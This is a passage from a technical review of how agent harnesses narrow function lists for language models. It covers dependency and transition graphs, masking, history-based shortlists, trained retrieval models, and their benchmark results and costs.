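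The graph-tool-call benchmark file also includes results for larger models given 200 simple functions. Three GPT models went from 60 percent with the full list to 80 or 100 percent with a search tool, while three Claude models scored 100 percent both ways. Every score is a multiple of 20 percent, so there may have been as few as five tasks. The search tool again combined the graph with other signals.

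### Keeping the walk short

A walk can undo the benefit of a shortlist if each function has many links. The graph in *Firefly* (2026), built to generate practice tasks, has about 940 functions and 83,000 links, so each function has an average of 88 possible suppliers. Walking one step back from a single function would therefore add an average of 88 functions, or about 17,600 tokens at 200 tokens per function. A second step could reach most of the graph.

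Most of those links record only that one function could use another's output. Following only hard dependencies keeps the list much shorter. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a graph of 50,011 functions with 43,087 hard dependencies, where one function needs a value or state from another, and 104,416 soft ones, where the order is optional. Dropping the soft links reduces the average from 2.9 links per function to 0.9. Lumer and colleagues' walk treats direct and indirect dependencies alike, though they suggest prioritizing the direct ones.

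Limiting the depth or the number of functions also narrows the list, but it can break a chain. LIBRA goes back only one link and keeps at most two suppliers for each input, so it would miss Validate. Graph RAG-Tool Fusion would also miss it if limited to one prerequisite per starting function. The tokens used to list UpdateEmail and Login are then wasted, because the agent still can't complete the request.

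Son's library instead filters by type, following links only to functions in the same category that read data. Without a filter, a single request could bring in more than 12 unrelated prerequisites. Chains now have two to four steps. This suits a request to refund an order, where the missing function looks up the order number. It would work less well when the missing function is a login, as with the phone alarm in AppWorld, because logging in does more than read data.

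Reranking helps in a different way, by changing which chain comes first. Without it, 91.6 percent of Graph RAG-Tool Fusion's errors on ToolLinkOS occurred because the search had found the right function but not ranked it first. The prerequisites of the functions above it then filled the list, and the final cut removed some of the required functions. Reranking reduced this share to 43.6 percent. In another 30 percent of the remaining errors, the right function came first, but its own chain was too long for the list. Reranking can't fix those errors, but a longer list or fewer links could.

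A model can also score the functions found through a graph. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) compared two ways of using the same dependency graph. One used personalised PageRank, which ranks functions by how often a random walk from the starting points reaches them. The other used a language model to estimate how useful each possible call would be for reaching the goal. The language model did better in all six settings, by 8.3 points on average. The paper recommends using the graph as a first filter, which takes little compute, and leaving the decision to a scorer that has access to the arguments of each call.

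## Narrowing the list by the calls already made

The retrievers described so far mostly choose a shortlist from the request, before the agent has called anything. But the functions an agent needs change as it works. In the email example, Login is necessary at first but becomes a distractor once the user has signed in. A harness can make a new shortlist after every call, using a log of earlier tasks to predict which functions the agent will need next.

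### Counting what came next

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *ToolNet*, built a graph of transition links from recorded tasks. The weight of the link from function i to function j is the share of calls to i that j directly followed:

weight(i → j) = (times j came directly after i) ÷ (times i was called)

After each call, the harness shows the model only the functions linked from the last one called, with their weights. Every function also links to itself, so the model can repeat a call, and to an end marker. Before the first call there is no previous function, so an embedding retriever picks the starting point.

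The method shortens the list only if each function has few successors. In ToolBench, about 80 percent of the functions have fewer than six. But in two of ToolBench's three parts, over 90 percent of the functions appear fewer than six times in the recordings, and a function with five recorded calls can't have more than five successors. More recordings would probably produce longer lists.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, ToolNet raised the success rate on ToolBench from 61 to 69 percent and used 24 percent fewer tokens. The baseline agent received eight retrieved functions at each step, not the full list. On API-Bank, ToolNet raised accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, but the gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues removed the weights from the prompt. The gain there seems to have come from telling the model which functions were likely, not from hiding the others.

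### What the last call leaves out

Patel, Belli and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling*, point out that such counts mix different kinds of request. Suppose an assistant's log contains ten tasks in which it looked up each recipient's address separately and then wrote an email. Seven of the emails had one recipient each, and the other three had five each.

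| Next call after an address lookup | Seven emails to one person | Three emails to five people | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another address lookup | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Write the email | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 7 | 15 | 22 |

The graph gives another lookup a weight of 12 ÷ 22, or 55 percent, and writing the email a weight of 45 percent. For an email to a single recipient, it would therefore rank a second lookup above the correct next step, writing the email, even though most of the logged tasks needed only one lookup.

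Knowing more about the request would correct this, since all seven tasks with a single recipient went straight from the lookup to writing the email. A longer call history would also help, because seven of the ten tasks moved on to writing the email after one lookup, and the other three did so after five.

### Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval

Patel and colleagues' method, designed for small models on phones and similar devices, uses both the request and the calls so far. It has two variants. The clustering variant makes a separate graph for each kind of request:

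1. A small embedding model converts every recorded request into 384 numbers, and a standard program groups the requests whose numbers are similar.
2. For each group, the program counts which functions came next after each sequence of calls.
3. When a new request arrives, the harness finds the closest group. At each step it looks up the calls so far in that group's graph and gets the likely next functions, with their probabilities.

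The best number of groups was about a tenth of the number of recorded tasks, so an average group has about ten tasks and its probabilities are rough. In one example, a user wants to create a note, add text to it and then send a text message. After the note is created, the graph gives a probability of 0.714 to adding text and 0.286 to ending the plan. These are 5/7 and 2/7, rounded, so they could come from as few as seven recorded cases.

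The linear variant uses one trained layer instead of an explicit graph. It adds the names of the functions called so far to the request text, embeds the result, and uses the layer to compute a probability for each function. The harness keeps every function whose probability is above a threshold. For 17 functions, the layer has about 6,500 parameters, which take up almost no memory. TinyAgent's classifier is similar but takes only the request as input.

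With either variant, the harness then applies a hard mask, which removes every other function from the prompt. In the note example, the model can only add text or end the plan. The function that sends text messages is hidden, so the user's message can go out only if the retriever includes that function at a later step. A soft mask leaves all the functions visible and adds a list of the preferred ones. Hard masks worked best for the smaller models.

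The table shows how often, in percent, Qwen3 0.6B picked an acceptable next function with a hard mask. TaskBench's three parts cover AI models from Hugging Face, multimedia editing and everyday tasks.

| Method | TinyAgent (17 functions) | Hugging Face (24) | Multimedia (41) | Daily life (41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 5.9 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| BM25 | 23.1 | 8.3 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| Tool Graph Retriever, adapted | 21.5 | 14.6 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
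| TinyAgent's classifier | 25.6 | 20.5 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| ToolNet | 30.7 | 17.1 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Clustering variant | 43.3 | 27.5 | 24.4 | 28.2 |
| Linear variant | 65.1 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 58.9 |

Both variants beat every older method on all four datasets, and one TinyAgent request shows why. The user wants a PDF summarised, the summary added to a note, and the file emailed to a professor. Once the plan included opening and summarising the file, TinyAgent's classifier still favoured those two functions, because it had no record of the plan so far. ToolNet used only the last call, the summary, and gave seven functions probabilities between 5 and 20 percent. The linear variant returned the three functions still needed: one to add text to a note, one to find an address and one to write an email.

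Tool Graph Retriever blends each function's embedding with those of its neighbours. Its low score is little evidence for or against dependency links, because Patel and colleagues built its graph from recorded sequences instead of predicted dependencies, and the retriever kept the same shortlist for the whole plan.

The test also made prediction easier than it would be in real use. According to the published pseudocode, the harness supplied the correct earlier calls at every step, even if the model had chosen wrongly.

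### Larger models gain less from a mask

Patel and colleagues also compared the linear variant with the full list for models of different sizes. In this comparison, the prompt included each function's probability. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on two of the datasets.

| Model | TinyAgent, full list | TinyAgent, masked | Multimedia, full list | Multimedia, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
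| Qwen3 0.6B | 23.2 | 46.1 | 7.3 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 59.6 | 80.7 | 54.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3 | 89.0 | 78.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.0 | 92.5 | 81.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 94.2 | 81.6 | 73.7 |

The mask helped every model on TinyAgent, though GPT-4o gained much less than the small models. On TaskBench's multimedia tasks, it helped models with up to 4B parameters but lowered the accuracy of larger ones by 8 to 11 points. The larger models also lost accuracy on the other two parts of TaskBench. They could usually find the right function in a list of 41, and the mask sometimes removed it.

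The 0.6B model's score on TinyAgent fell from 65.1 percent in the earlier table to 46.1 percent here. The probabilities in the prompt may have made it harder for such a small model to choose correctly. ToolNet's score fell too, to 22.0 percent, slightly below the 23.2 percent for the full list. ToolNet's advantage for the smallest model therefore depends on how the prompt presents the functions.

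A model that usually chooses the right function can still get most plans wrong. With the linear variant, Qwen3 4B chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time on TinyAgent, but only 16.9 percent of its plans had every function and argument right. Plans average 4.5 calls, so if errors were independent, about 38 percent of plans would have had all the right functions. Wrong arguments probably account for much of the gap between 38 and 16.9 percent. The result was still clearly better than with the full list, where 5.0 percent of plans were fully correct. On the multimedia tasks, the same model's success rate rose from 6.8 to 30.9 percent.

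The linear variant can also choose a function by itself. Its top suggestion on TinyAgent was correct 85 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the length of the plan. The 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models all did worse when they chose from its list. With small models, a harness might get better results by taking the top suggestion and using the model only to write the arguments.

### AutoTool: skipping the model

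*AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) goes further and lets ordinary software make some of the calls, including the arguments, on the grounds that many steps are routine. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, agents followed "go to" with "look around" 88.7 percent of the time. Without any history, the next action was about as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely options (3.50 bits of entropy). Knowing the last action reduced this to about six options (2.52 bits), and knowing the last two reduced it to about four (1.93 bits).

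Before each call to the model, AutoTool does the following:

1. It finds recorded sequences that contain the last two calls and lists what came next.
2. It scores each candidate by its frequency and by how well its description matches the model's latest written thought. Few recordings mean a low frequency score.
3. If the best score passes a threshold, it looks for the arguments. The graph also records which earlier inputs and outputs usually supply each parameter, so AutoTool can copy the value from there. Otherwise it tries the agent's current state, such as its location.
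4. If it finds every required argument, it runs the function. If not, the model decides as usual.

AutoTool never skips the model twice in a row and makes at most 30 percent of the calls itself. The table shows results with Llama 4 Scout for two common types of agent. ReAct agents alternate between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion agents also review their mistakes. Progress is the average share of a task's subgoals that the agent reached.

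| Agent and tasks | Model calls, without → with AutoTool | Progress, percent |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, household | 24.1 → 20.4 | 39.4 → 53.1 |
| ReAct, science | 23.3 → 17.8 | 71.6 → 70.8 |
| ReAct, academic database | 7.6 → 6.3 | 90.1 → 89.5 |
| Reflexion, household | 30.7 → 23.7 | 48.1 → 45.3 |
| Reflexion, science | 24.9 → 19.5 | 73.0 → 71.2 |
| Reflexion, academic database | 8.9 → 7.1 | 91.7 → 92.3 |

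AutoTool cut model calls by 15 to 24 percent, even though it started each test with an empty graph. Progress usually changed by less than 3 points. It rose much more on household tasks with ReAct, probably because an extra feature made the agent check its valid actions after repeated failures. The Reflexion agent didn't have this feature, and its progress on the same tasks fell.

The calls that AutoTool made without the model often failed. According to an appendix to an earlier version of *AutoTool* (2025), these calls succeeded 22 to 30 percent of the time on household tasks and 67 to 77 percent on the academic database. In one case, an agent was holding a CD that belonged in a safe, and AutoTool tried to put it in a drawer in another part of the room. In another, it tried to open a sink, because agents often open whatever they have just walked to. Such mistakes matter little in a simulation,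 but a harness that sent emails this way could do harm, so skipping the model is safest for functions that only read data.

### A function with no history

When a developer adds a function, no recorded sequence contains it, so ToolNet would never show it after another call. The linear variant needs retraining before it can suggest the function, like TinyAgent's classifier, and the clustering variant has no counts for it.

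Patel and colleagues suggest showing the full list whenever the retriever's confidence is low, but they did not test this. This fallback would help with unfamiliar requests but often not with new functions. Suppose an email assistant gains a function that schedules a message for later. After an address lookup, the retriever still predicts with high confidence that the next step is to write an email, because that is the next step in the logged calls, so the full list never appears. A harness could avoid this by keeping every new function visible until it has enough recorded calls, or by adding the best matches from a search of the function descriptions.

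### A correct step that the mask hides

A threshold can hide a function every time it is needed. The lowest threshold Patel and colleagues tried for the linear variant was 0.2. If a function is the right next step in one of ten similar situations, a well-calibrated classifier gives it a probability of 0.1, so the mask removes it in all ten, including the one where it is needed. These omissions also add up over a plan. If the mask hides the needed function at 5 percent of steps, about 23 percent of five-step plans become impossible.

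Conversations make the next call even harder to predict, because the user's next message may have nothing to do with the last function. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, tested ToolNet with nine open models of 2 to 120 billion parameters. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, all nine did worse with ToolNet than with the full list, by an average of 12 points. The largest, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 49.4 to 27.5 percent. On ToolSandbox, ToolNet used 32 percent fewer tokens and scores fell by about 2 points on average. In five of the ToolSandbox scenarios where Mistral Small 3.2 did worse with ToolNet, the function the model needed was missing from the list, and the model answered or gave up without calling it.

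A harness can use the same predictions without hiding any tools. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes an agent that writes several candidate calls. Each candidate starts with a score of 1.0 and gains 0.15 if it begins with one of the eight tools most likely to come next, so an unusual call can still be chosen.

H-EPM, another method that Hwang and colleagues tested, keeps the full list and suggests two likely next functions. It significantly improved scores in only four of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and the suggestions seem to have contributed little. On ToolSandbox, Mistral Small scored 54.5 percent alone and 60.3 percent with H-EPM, and removing the suggestions lowered the score only to 60.2 percent. Just instructing the model not to give up before trying the available functions gave 59.4 percent.

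Even when Hwang and colleagues always suggested the correct next function, Mistral Small reached only 68.2 percent. They classified 138 of the remaining failures across three models, and only six were wrong choices of function. In 81 cases, the model made an unnecessary call or failed to make a necessary one, and in 44 it wrote wrong arguments. Written advice drawn from the same recorded tasks, such as advice to get the current date before counting the days until Christmas, worked better than H-EPM in most settings.

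### A workflow that changes

Suppose a company starts requiring a security code between Login and UpdateEmail. The log contains only the old sequence, so ToolNet shows UpdateEmail after Login and hides the new function that checks the code. UpdateEmail then fails. ToolNet's basic graph counts only completed tasks, and no agent that uses the mask can complete the new sequence, so that sequence may never enter the log.

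A harness should learn from agents that could see every function. Otherwise, the counts in *TRACER* would partly reflect which functions earlier agents had been shown. AutoTool is less exposed to this problem because the model still has the full list for at least 70 percent of the calls.

Liu and colleagues tested an easier kind of change. They gave ToolNet two identical login functions and broke one after 50 tasks. A language model scored each call, the broken function's weight fell, and the agent switched to the working one. This worked because the replacement was already in the graph.

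Hiding unusual steps can help when a procedure is stable. In *TRACER*'s banking tasks, an agent must unlock a sensitive function before calling it. In one example, GPT-5.4 skipped this step when it had the full list. The history-based shortlist prevented the mistake because the unlocking came first in every successful recording.

### A wrong call early on

An early mistake can also make later shortlists worse. *TRACER* stores recorded sequences as a tree and looks up all the calls made since the user's last message. If no recorded task began with the same calls, it searches the tool descriptions instead.

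As reported earlier, GPT-5.4 chose better from 5 of 128 functions than from all of them when the harness supplied the correct earlier calls. This advantage mostly disappeared when the agent continued from its own calls. In 8 of 12 tests, covering three catalogues and four list lengths, GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks with a shortened list than with the full one. On the 128-function catalogue, it had to see about 30 functions to do as well as it did with the full list, but that still used 61 percent fewer tokens per step. GPT-5.4-mini gained 14 to 15 points on the same catalogue at every list length, so a weaker model may benefit even if some of the lists are poor.

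A single wrong call can lead to a sequence that isn't in the tree, and the share of such steps roughly tripled when the agent used its own calls. Searching the descriptions instead worked poorly. Showing the full list at those steps would have raised accuracy there by an average of 38 points and kept 84 percent of the token savings. A shorter history might also help. When *TRACER* used only the last two calls, 9.6 percent of steps fell outside the tree, versus 12.4 percent with the full history. Accuracy was 1.5 to 2.9 points higher, which could be chance.

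Some functions are hard to predict from earlier calls. In the banking tasks, for example, agents search documents at almost any point. Keeping three such general functions always visible raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on those tasks by 5.8 points, but lowered it slightly on other tasks, where the extra functions were mostly distractors.

### From 17 functions to hundreds

Patel and colleagues used catalogues of only 17 to 41 functions, so their experiments can't show how well a log of past calls narrows a long list.

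Larger catalogues also need more history. Seventeen functions allow 4,913 sequences of three calls, and 500 functions allow 125 million. Most would never occur, but the log still has to cover the useful ones. On TinyAgent, accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 recorded tasks, and the linear variant got much worse with fewer than 1,000.

*TRACER*'s 128 functions are closer to a realistic catalogue. Only ToolNet's test on ToolBench used thousands of functions (3,992), and the model it tested is now very old. In that test, a retriever trained on ToolBench chose the starting function, so the log of past calls narrowed the list only from the second step on.

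## Whether a graph is worth its cost

A tool graph takes more work to build and maintain than an embedding search, so it has to find functions that the search would miss. The argument for building one depends on five claims:

1. A shorter list helps the model in question.
2. Some required functions do not resemble the request.
3. Those functions have links to others that do resemble it.
4. Developers can identify the links accurately and cheaply.
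5. Following the links does not fill the shortlist with harmful distractors.

The email example meets all five by design, but a real catalogue may fail on any of them. Researchers have tested the last one least.

### Whether the model needs a shorter list

Caldeira's small models gained 47 to 86 points from a shortlist, whereas most of the best models in Xu and colleagues' test lost little accuracy with 128 functions. The benefit can vary almost as much between models in the same experiment. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with all 100 functions visible, so no filter could have raised its success rate. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, completed 48 percent of the tasks with the full list and 94 percent with the paper's filter.

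Narrowing the tool list can also make a strong model perform worse. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on tasks that use live MCP servers. Another model scored its work from 0 to 10. Kimi averaged 4.38 with every schema in the prompt, 4.11 when it had to open servers as it needed them, and 3.62 when it also had to request each schema by name. The last arrangement used 23 percent fewer tokens. Gupta and colleagues think Kimi did worse because its training hadn't prepared it to work from partial lists. For a model like this, a shorter list may only save tokens, and a plain shortlist can do that without a graph.

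### How often requests leave a function out

Li and colleagues list four kinds of prerequisite that users tend not to mention: logging in, looking up an identifier, preparing the system's state and converting a format. Some of the functions that meet these prerequisites only just miss the shortlist. For one BFCL request, the function that shows the end of a file ranked third and the function that creates the file ranked 16th, so a shortlist of 16 functions instead of 15 would have included both.

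Hidden prerequisites seem rare in ToolBench. When Zhou and colleagues cleaned the answers to ToolBench's G3 training requests, they removed only 5,069 of 57,836 recorded functions, or about 9 percent, and not all of those were prerequisites. Hidden prerequisites matter more in AppWorld, where tasks are longer and apps often require a login first.

How developers divide work among functions also affects how useful a graph is. Gao and colleagues found that the share of functions with dependencies differed between catalogues, because a function that does a whole job depends less on others than one that does a small part of it. A developer who controls the email system could write a single function that checks the password, signs the user in and changes the address, so the agent would need no link to Login. If login functions are the only ones that keep being left out, the harness could instead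 always show them.

### Whether a search would find them anyway

A link helps only if the search finds the function at one end of it. Even with tested links, Li and colleagues' 15-function shortlists left out 59 percent of the functions that AppWorld tasks required.

An agent that can search more than once may also find a prerequisite without a graph. Li and colleagues added their graph to an agent that writes a new query after each result, and let the agent search ten times. The table shows how many points the graph added to recall. The second column averages three models of 9 to 12 billion parameters.

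| Benchmark | One search | Ten searches |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 12.0 | 8.5 |
| SciToolEval | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 4.6 | 3.6 |

Repeated searching made the graph almost unnecessary on SciToolEval, but the graph kept most of its advantage on AppWorld, probably because an agent doesn't search for a login tool until something fails.

### What accurate links cost

Reading the documentation takes the least effort of any way to find links, but it is unreliable. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* reports that models working from documentation alone classified the links in Lee and colleagues' dataset with only 42.3 to 70.0 percent accuracy. Running the functions gives better evidence. However, *GOAT* (2025), which uses a dependency graph to train agents, describes having a model test every output against every input as prohibitively expensive, so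 it first removes clearly incompatible pairs with filters that need little computation.

Li and colleagues keep the cost down by using the language model once per function instead of once per pair. The model writes a record of how to call the function, which outputs other functions could reuse, and what success looks like. It can revise the record twice, so a catalogue of 500 functions takes at most 1,500 model calls. Ordinary software then tests the pairs:

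1. It runs the first function and passes its output to the second.
2. If that works, it restores the environment and calls the second function again with a made-up value, or with no value if the input is optional.
3. It records a dependency if the second call fails.

A payment card's ID and a transaction's ID may both be whole numbers, but a function that takes a transaction ID will reject a card ID. To find dependencies such as a required login, the software makes the same call before and after running the possible prerequisite.

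These tests need a copy of the system that the software can reset, which many developers won't have for services that send email or move money. A passed test covers only the inputs and the state that the software tried. When a function changes, someone has to test its links again.

A graph is worth building only if it will serve enough requests. In *ToolGraph as a Q-Function*, building the graph cost about as much as handling the requests in the experiment. Suppose a graph takes 1,500 model calls to build, one request in ten has a hidden prerequisite, and the graph saves two calls on each of those requests. It would break even after 7,500 requests, excluding the setup of the test environment.

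### FuncBenchGen and the harm from connected functions

A graph adds functions because they are connected to other functions, and these may be the ones that confuse a model most. Maekawa and colleagues tested the effect of such neighbours with FuncBenchGen, a program that generates tasks from dependency graphs hidden from the model.

The functions have meaningless names such as func_yep, and their descriptions give only the types of their inputs and output. The model receives the functions, some starting values and the name of a variable whose value it must find. It has to work out a sequence of calls by matching the type one function produces to the type another needs. If any input is wrong, the function returns a random number instead of an error, so the model may not detect its mistake.

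Each task requires 5, 10 or 20 functions and includes 0, 10, 20 or 40 irrelevant ones. A connected irrelevant function accepts the output of a required function, so the model can call it correctly, but the result is useless for the task. In the email example, this could be a DeleteAccount function that accepts the session token from Login. An unconnected function doesn't accept any required function's output.

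The table shows success rates in percent. The first three rows average over all the lists, and the last two cover only lists with no irrelevant functions.

| Model and lists | 5 required | 10 required | 20 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all lists | 72.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all lists | 46.5 | 14.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1, all lists | 12.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5, nothing irrelevant | 80.0 | 28.9 | 14.0 |
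| Gemini 2.5 Pro, nothing irrelevant | 65.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

GPT-5's success rate fell from 72.5 to 15.0 percent as the number of required functions rose from 5 to 20. It fell just as steeply, from 80 to 14 percent, when the list contained only the required functions, so even a perfect shortlist could not have prevented most of the drop. Success also depended on the length of the chain of dependent calls. With ten required functions, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90 percent of the time when no call had to wait for more than one earlier step, but less than 30 percent of the time when the longest chain had four to eight links.

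Connected irrelevant functions reduced performance further in all seven models. If the published averages cover the same runs, GPT-5 with five required functions succeeded roughly 57 percent of the time when every irrelevant function was connected and roughly 79 percent when half or none were. It succeeded 80 percent of the time with no irrelevant functions, so a longer list did little harm by itself.

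Reasoning partly protected GPT-5 from the effect of irrelevant functions. When Maekawa and colleagues set its reasoning to the minimum, it succeeded in more than half of the five-function tasks without irrelevant functions, but in fewer than 20 percent of those with them. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The minimal-reasoning result may be most relevant to small models, which often have to answer quickly on limited hardware.

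### Whether a graph selects those functions

A correct dependency walk would exclude FuncBenchGen's connected distractors. They all use the output of a required function, while the walk goes from the function the user wants back to the functions that supply its inputs. Starting from UpdateEmail, it reaches Login and Validate but not DeleteAccount.

Other ways of using a graph don't have this protection. Blending uses links in both directions, which may explain the unneeded functions in Gao and colleagues' account-deletion example. A transition graph selects functions that have followed the last call, so if some users delete their accounts after logging in, it will include DeleteAccount even when a user only wants to change an email address. Even a dependency walk adds unneeded functions if it starts from a distractor.

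Each input in FuncBenchGen also has only one possible source, but in a real catalogue many functions may return an email address or a user ID. A backward walk that follows every compatible link would select all of them.

Defenders of graphs can correctly reply that a true dependency is much narrower than a match between types, but this depends on how strictly the developer defines a dependency. Even with the links that experts approved for Lee and colleagues, the average AppWorld function had 32 possible suppliers. Li and colleagues applied a stricter standard by running the functions, but they also kept some links between functions that are merely compatible.

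The AppWorld shortlists built with the graph contained about 3.3 required functions out of 15, compared with 2.3 for embeddings alone. Both kinds of list therefore had about 12 distractors, with slightly fewer in the graph's. The study doesn't show whether the graph's distractors were more confusing. To find out, researchers could give a model the required functions plus 12 others, chosen either through the graph or by similarity to the request, and compare how often it picks correctly.

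*Tools Are Not Islands* points out that graph-based retrievers typically still score each function separately. Scoring the shortlist as a whole might help remove redundant suppliers.

A better tool list would not fix GPT-5's most common error, which was calling a function with a value it had not yet obtained. This accounted for about 80 percent of its faulty calls, and the rest used a wrong value. Maekawa and colleagues had more success when they simply made the harness repeat all known values after each call. This raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5 to 81.3 percent on tasks with five required functions, without removing any distractors.

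### Showing only the next function

The filter in *ToolChoiceConfusion* uses a method called causal minimal tool filtering to show only the functions needed for the next step. Each function has a record of what it needs and what it produces. For the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM", the harness does the following:

1. It lists what it already knows (the date, a description of the appointment and the new time) and sets the goal, an updated event.
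2. It searches the records for the shortest sequence of functions that leads to the goal. Here, search_events finds the event's ID, and update_event needs that ID.
3. It shows the model only search_events.
4. Once the ID is known, it repeats the search and shows only update_event.

The test had 102 tasks, 100 invented functions and four models. The table gives averages over all four.

| Functions shown | Number per step | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
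|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Best five by keywords | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Best ten by keywords | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| All with available inputs | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| All on the path to the goal | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Only the next on the path | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

In the fourth row, the models did much worse with a list of compatible functions than with the full list. The shorter list had about six functions instead of 100, and it should always have included the correct next function, because that function's inputs were available. Hiding later steps may have made the wrong functions look better. If the model can't see update_event, for example, it may use create_event to put a new appointment at 4 PM.

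The 99 percent in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the harness showed the model only one function and required it to choose exactly one. The search through the records had already selected that function. Those records were complete and written by hand, and they also determined how the simulated functions behaved. The harness also had the goal in advance. A real system would have to turn the user's words into the goal "event updated", which may be as hard as choosing update_event.

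Maintaining the graph is another problem. The paper recommends checking the records and tracking their versions. It also suggests showing a few extra functions when a call fails or the harness finds no path.

### Training a small model to search

Developers can train the model instead of adding structure to the catalogue. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to find functions in three stages. The model first divides the request into steps. BM25 then retrieves up to 15 functions for each step, and the model selects one.

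Training started with worked examples from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters. It continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained tries many answers and the high-scoring ones are made more likely. A plan scored well if each step led BM25 to rank a different required function near the top. A selection scored 1 if it was the required function and 0 otherwise.

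The table shows how often, in percent, the models chose exactly the recorded set of functions. Training used only ToolBench G3 requests.

| Model | ToolBench G3 | TaskBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 40.3 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 41.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 20.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, best prompt | 30.6 | 80.6 |

On ToolBench, even the smallest trained model scored higher than Maverick. Part of this lead probably comes from the answer key. The trained models were trained on about 20,000 requests whose answers had been cleaned in the same way as the test answers, whereas Maverick had no such examples showing which functions would be counted as correct.

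The method also assumes that no step needs another step's output. For the email request, the plan would probably have one step, changing the address, and the model would never search for Login. The cleaned answer key tends to omit such functions too, so the 41.5 percent doesn't measure how well the method finds hidden prerequisites. TaskBench includes tasks whose functions depend on one another, and Maverick scored 8 points higher than the trained models there. Zhou and colleagues think the trained models' planning stage lacked knowledge of the new subjects. The assumption of independent steps could also have contributed, and the size of the gap is uncertain because the test had only 103 requests.

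Training and graphs can work together. When Zhou and colleagues replaced BM25 with COLT, the retriever that learns from past requests which functions belong together, all three models improved without further training. But COLT had also learned from ToolBench requests, so its graphs may not have caused the improvement.

*ToolSearcher* trains a model to write its own search queries, for up to eight rounds with five results each. Training rewards a search when it finds a required function for the first time. It rewards the final choice only if the searches have found every required function, so the model isn't rewarded for lucky guesses. The table shows the F1 scores of Qwen3 4B in percent. Search-R1 is a simpler training method that rewards only the final answer.

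| Functions in the catalogue | Untrained | Search-R1 | *ToolSearcher* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 57.3 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| 8,000 | 52.0 | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| 16,000 | 40.8 | 50.5 | 53.1 |

Training added 12 to 13 points at every catalogue size, but scores still fell as the catalogue grew. The simpler training method did nearly as well, so most of the gain didn't depend on which method was used. With 16,000 functions, the trained 4B model came within 4 points of GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task.

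Most of *ToolSearcher*'s training tasks needed functions that work side by side rather than in sequence. Training still raised the share of required functions that the 4B model selected on AppWorld from 35.5 to 54.3 percent. A second model that wrote code with the selected functions completed 37.2 percent of the easier tasks, up from 15.2 percent. The trained model missed almost half of the required functions, and dependency links might recover some of them.

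Gupta and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to open servers, request schemas and write short Python programs that call the functions. For each training task, GPT-5 wrote a checklist, and a 30-billion-parameter model used it to score the attempts. Before any training, writing programs instead of separate calls raised the 4B model's score from 2.36 to 2.94. After training, it scored 4.15, close to Kimi's 4.38 with the full list. They didn't test the small model with the full list, so we can't tell from their results how much loading schemas gradually helped.

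All three projects trained on eight data-centre GPUs. In Zhou and colleagues' reinforcement learning, each model produced about 300,000 outputs. But a developer may have to train a model only once, whereas every new catalogue needs its own graph. Zhou and colleagues' 8B model also beat Maverick on two benchmarks with entirely different functions.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the main costs. The graph is the kind that Li and colleagues build by running functions.

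| Method | What it takes to build | What a new function takes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shortlist | An embedding of each description | One embedding |
| Grouping by server | A clear description of each group | A place in a group |
| Tested graph | Up to three model calls per function, and a resettable test environment | The same calls, and tests against existing functions |
| Trained model | Thousands of solved requests or scored tasks, and several large GPUs | Usually nothing |

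A plain shortlist is the best starting point because it takes so little work to set up. The developer can then look at failed requests to see which functions were missing from the list. If the missing functions ranked just below the cut-off, a longer list will fix most of the failures. If they ranked far down but a function on the list depends on them, a graph could have found them. A graph could fix at most this second group of failures, so the developer can estimate its value before building it by measuring how large that group is.

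A graph makes the most sense for a stable tool catalogue that handles many requests, has many hidden prerequisites and has a safe environment for testing them. Company systems with separate functions for logins, lookups and changes may fit this description, but a collection of public MCP servers that changes every week does not.

Grouping by server suits tasks that stay within one or two clearly described services, although a good embedding search may do better, as it did in Gillespie and Perry's test. Grouping is a poor way to find prerequisites in other services. Training suits a developer who has to use a small model with many catalogues, or with one that changes often, if most tasks consist of independent steps.

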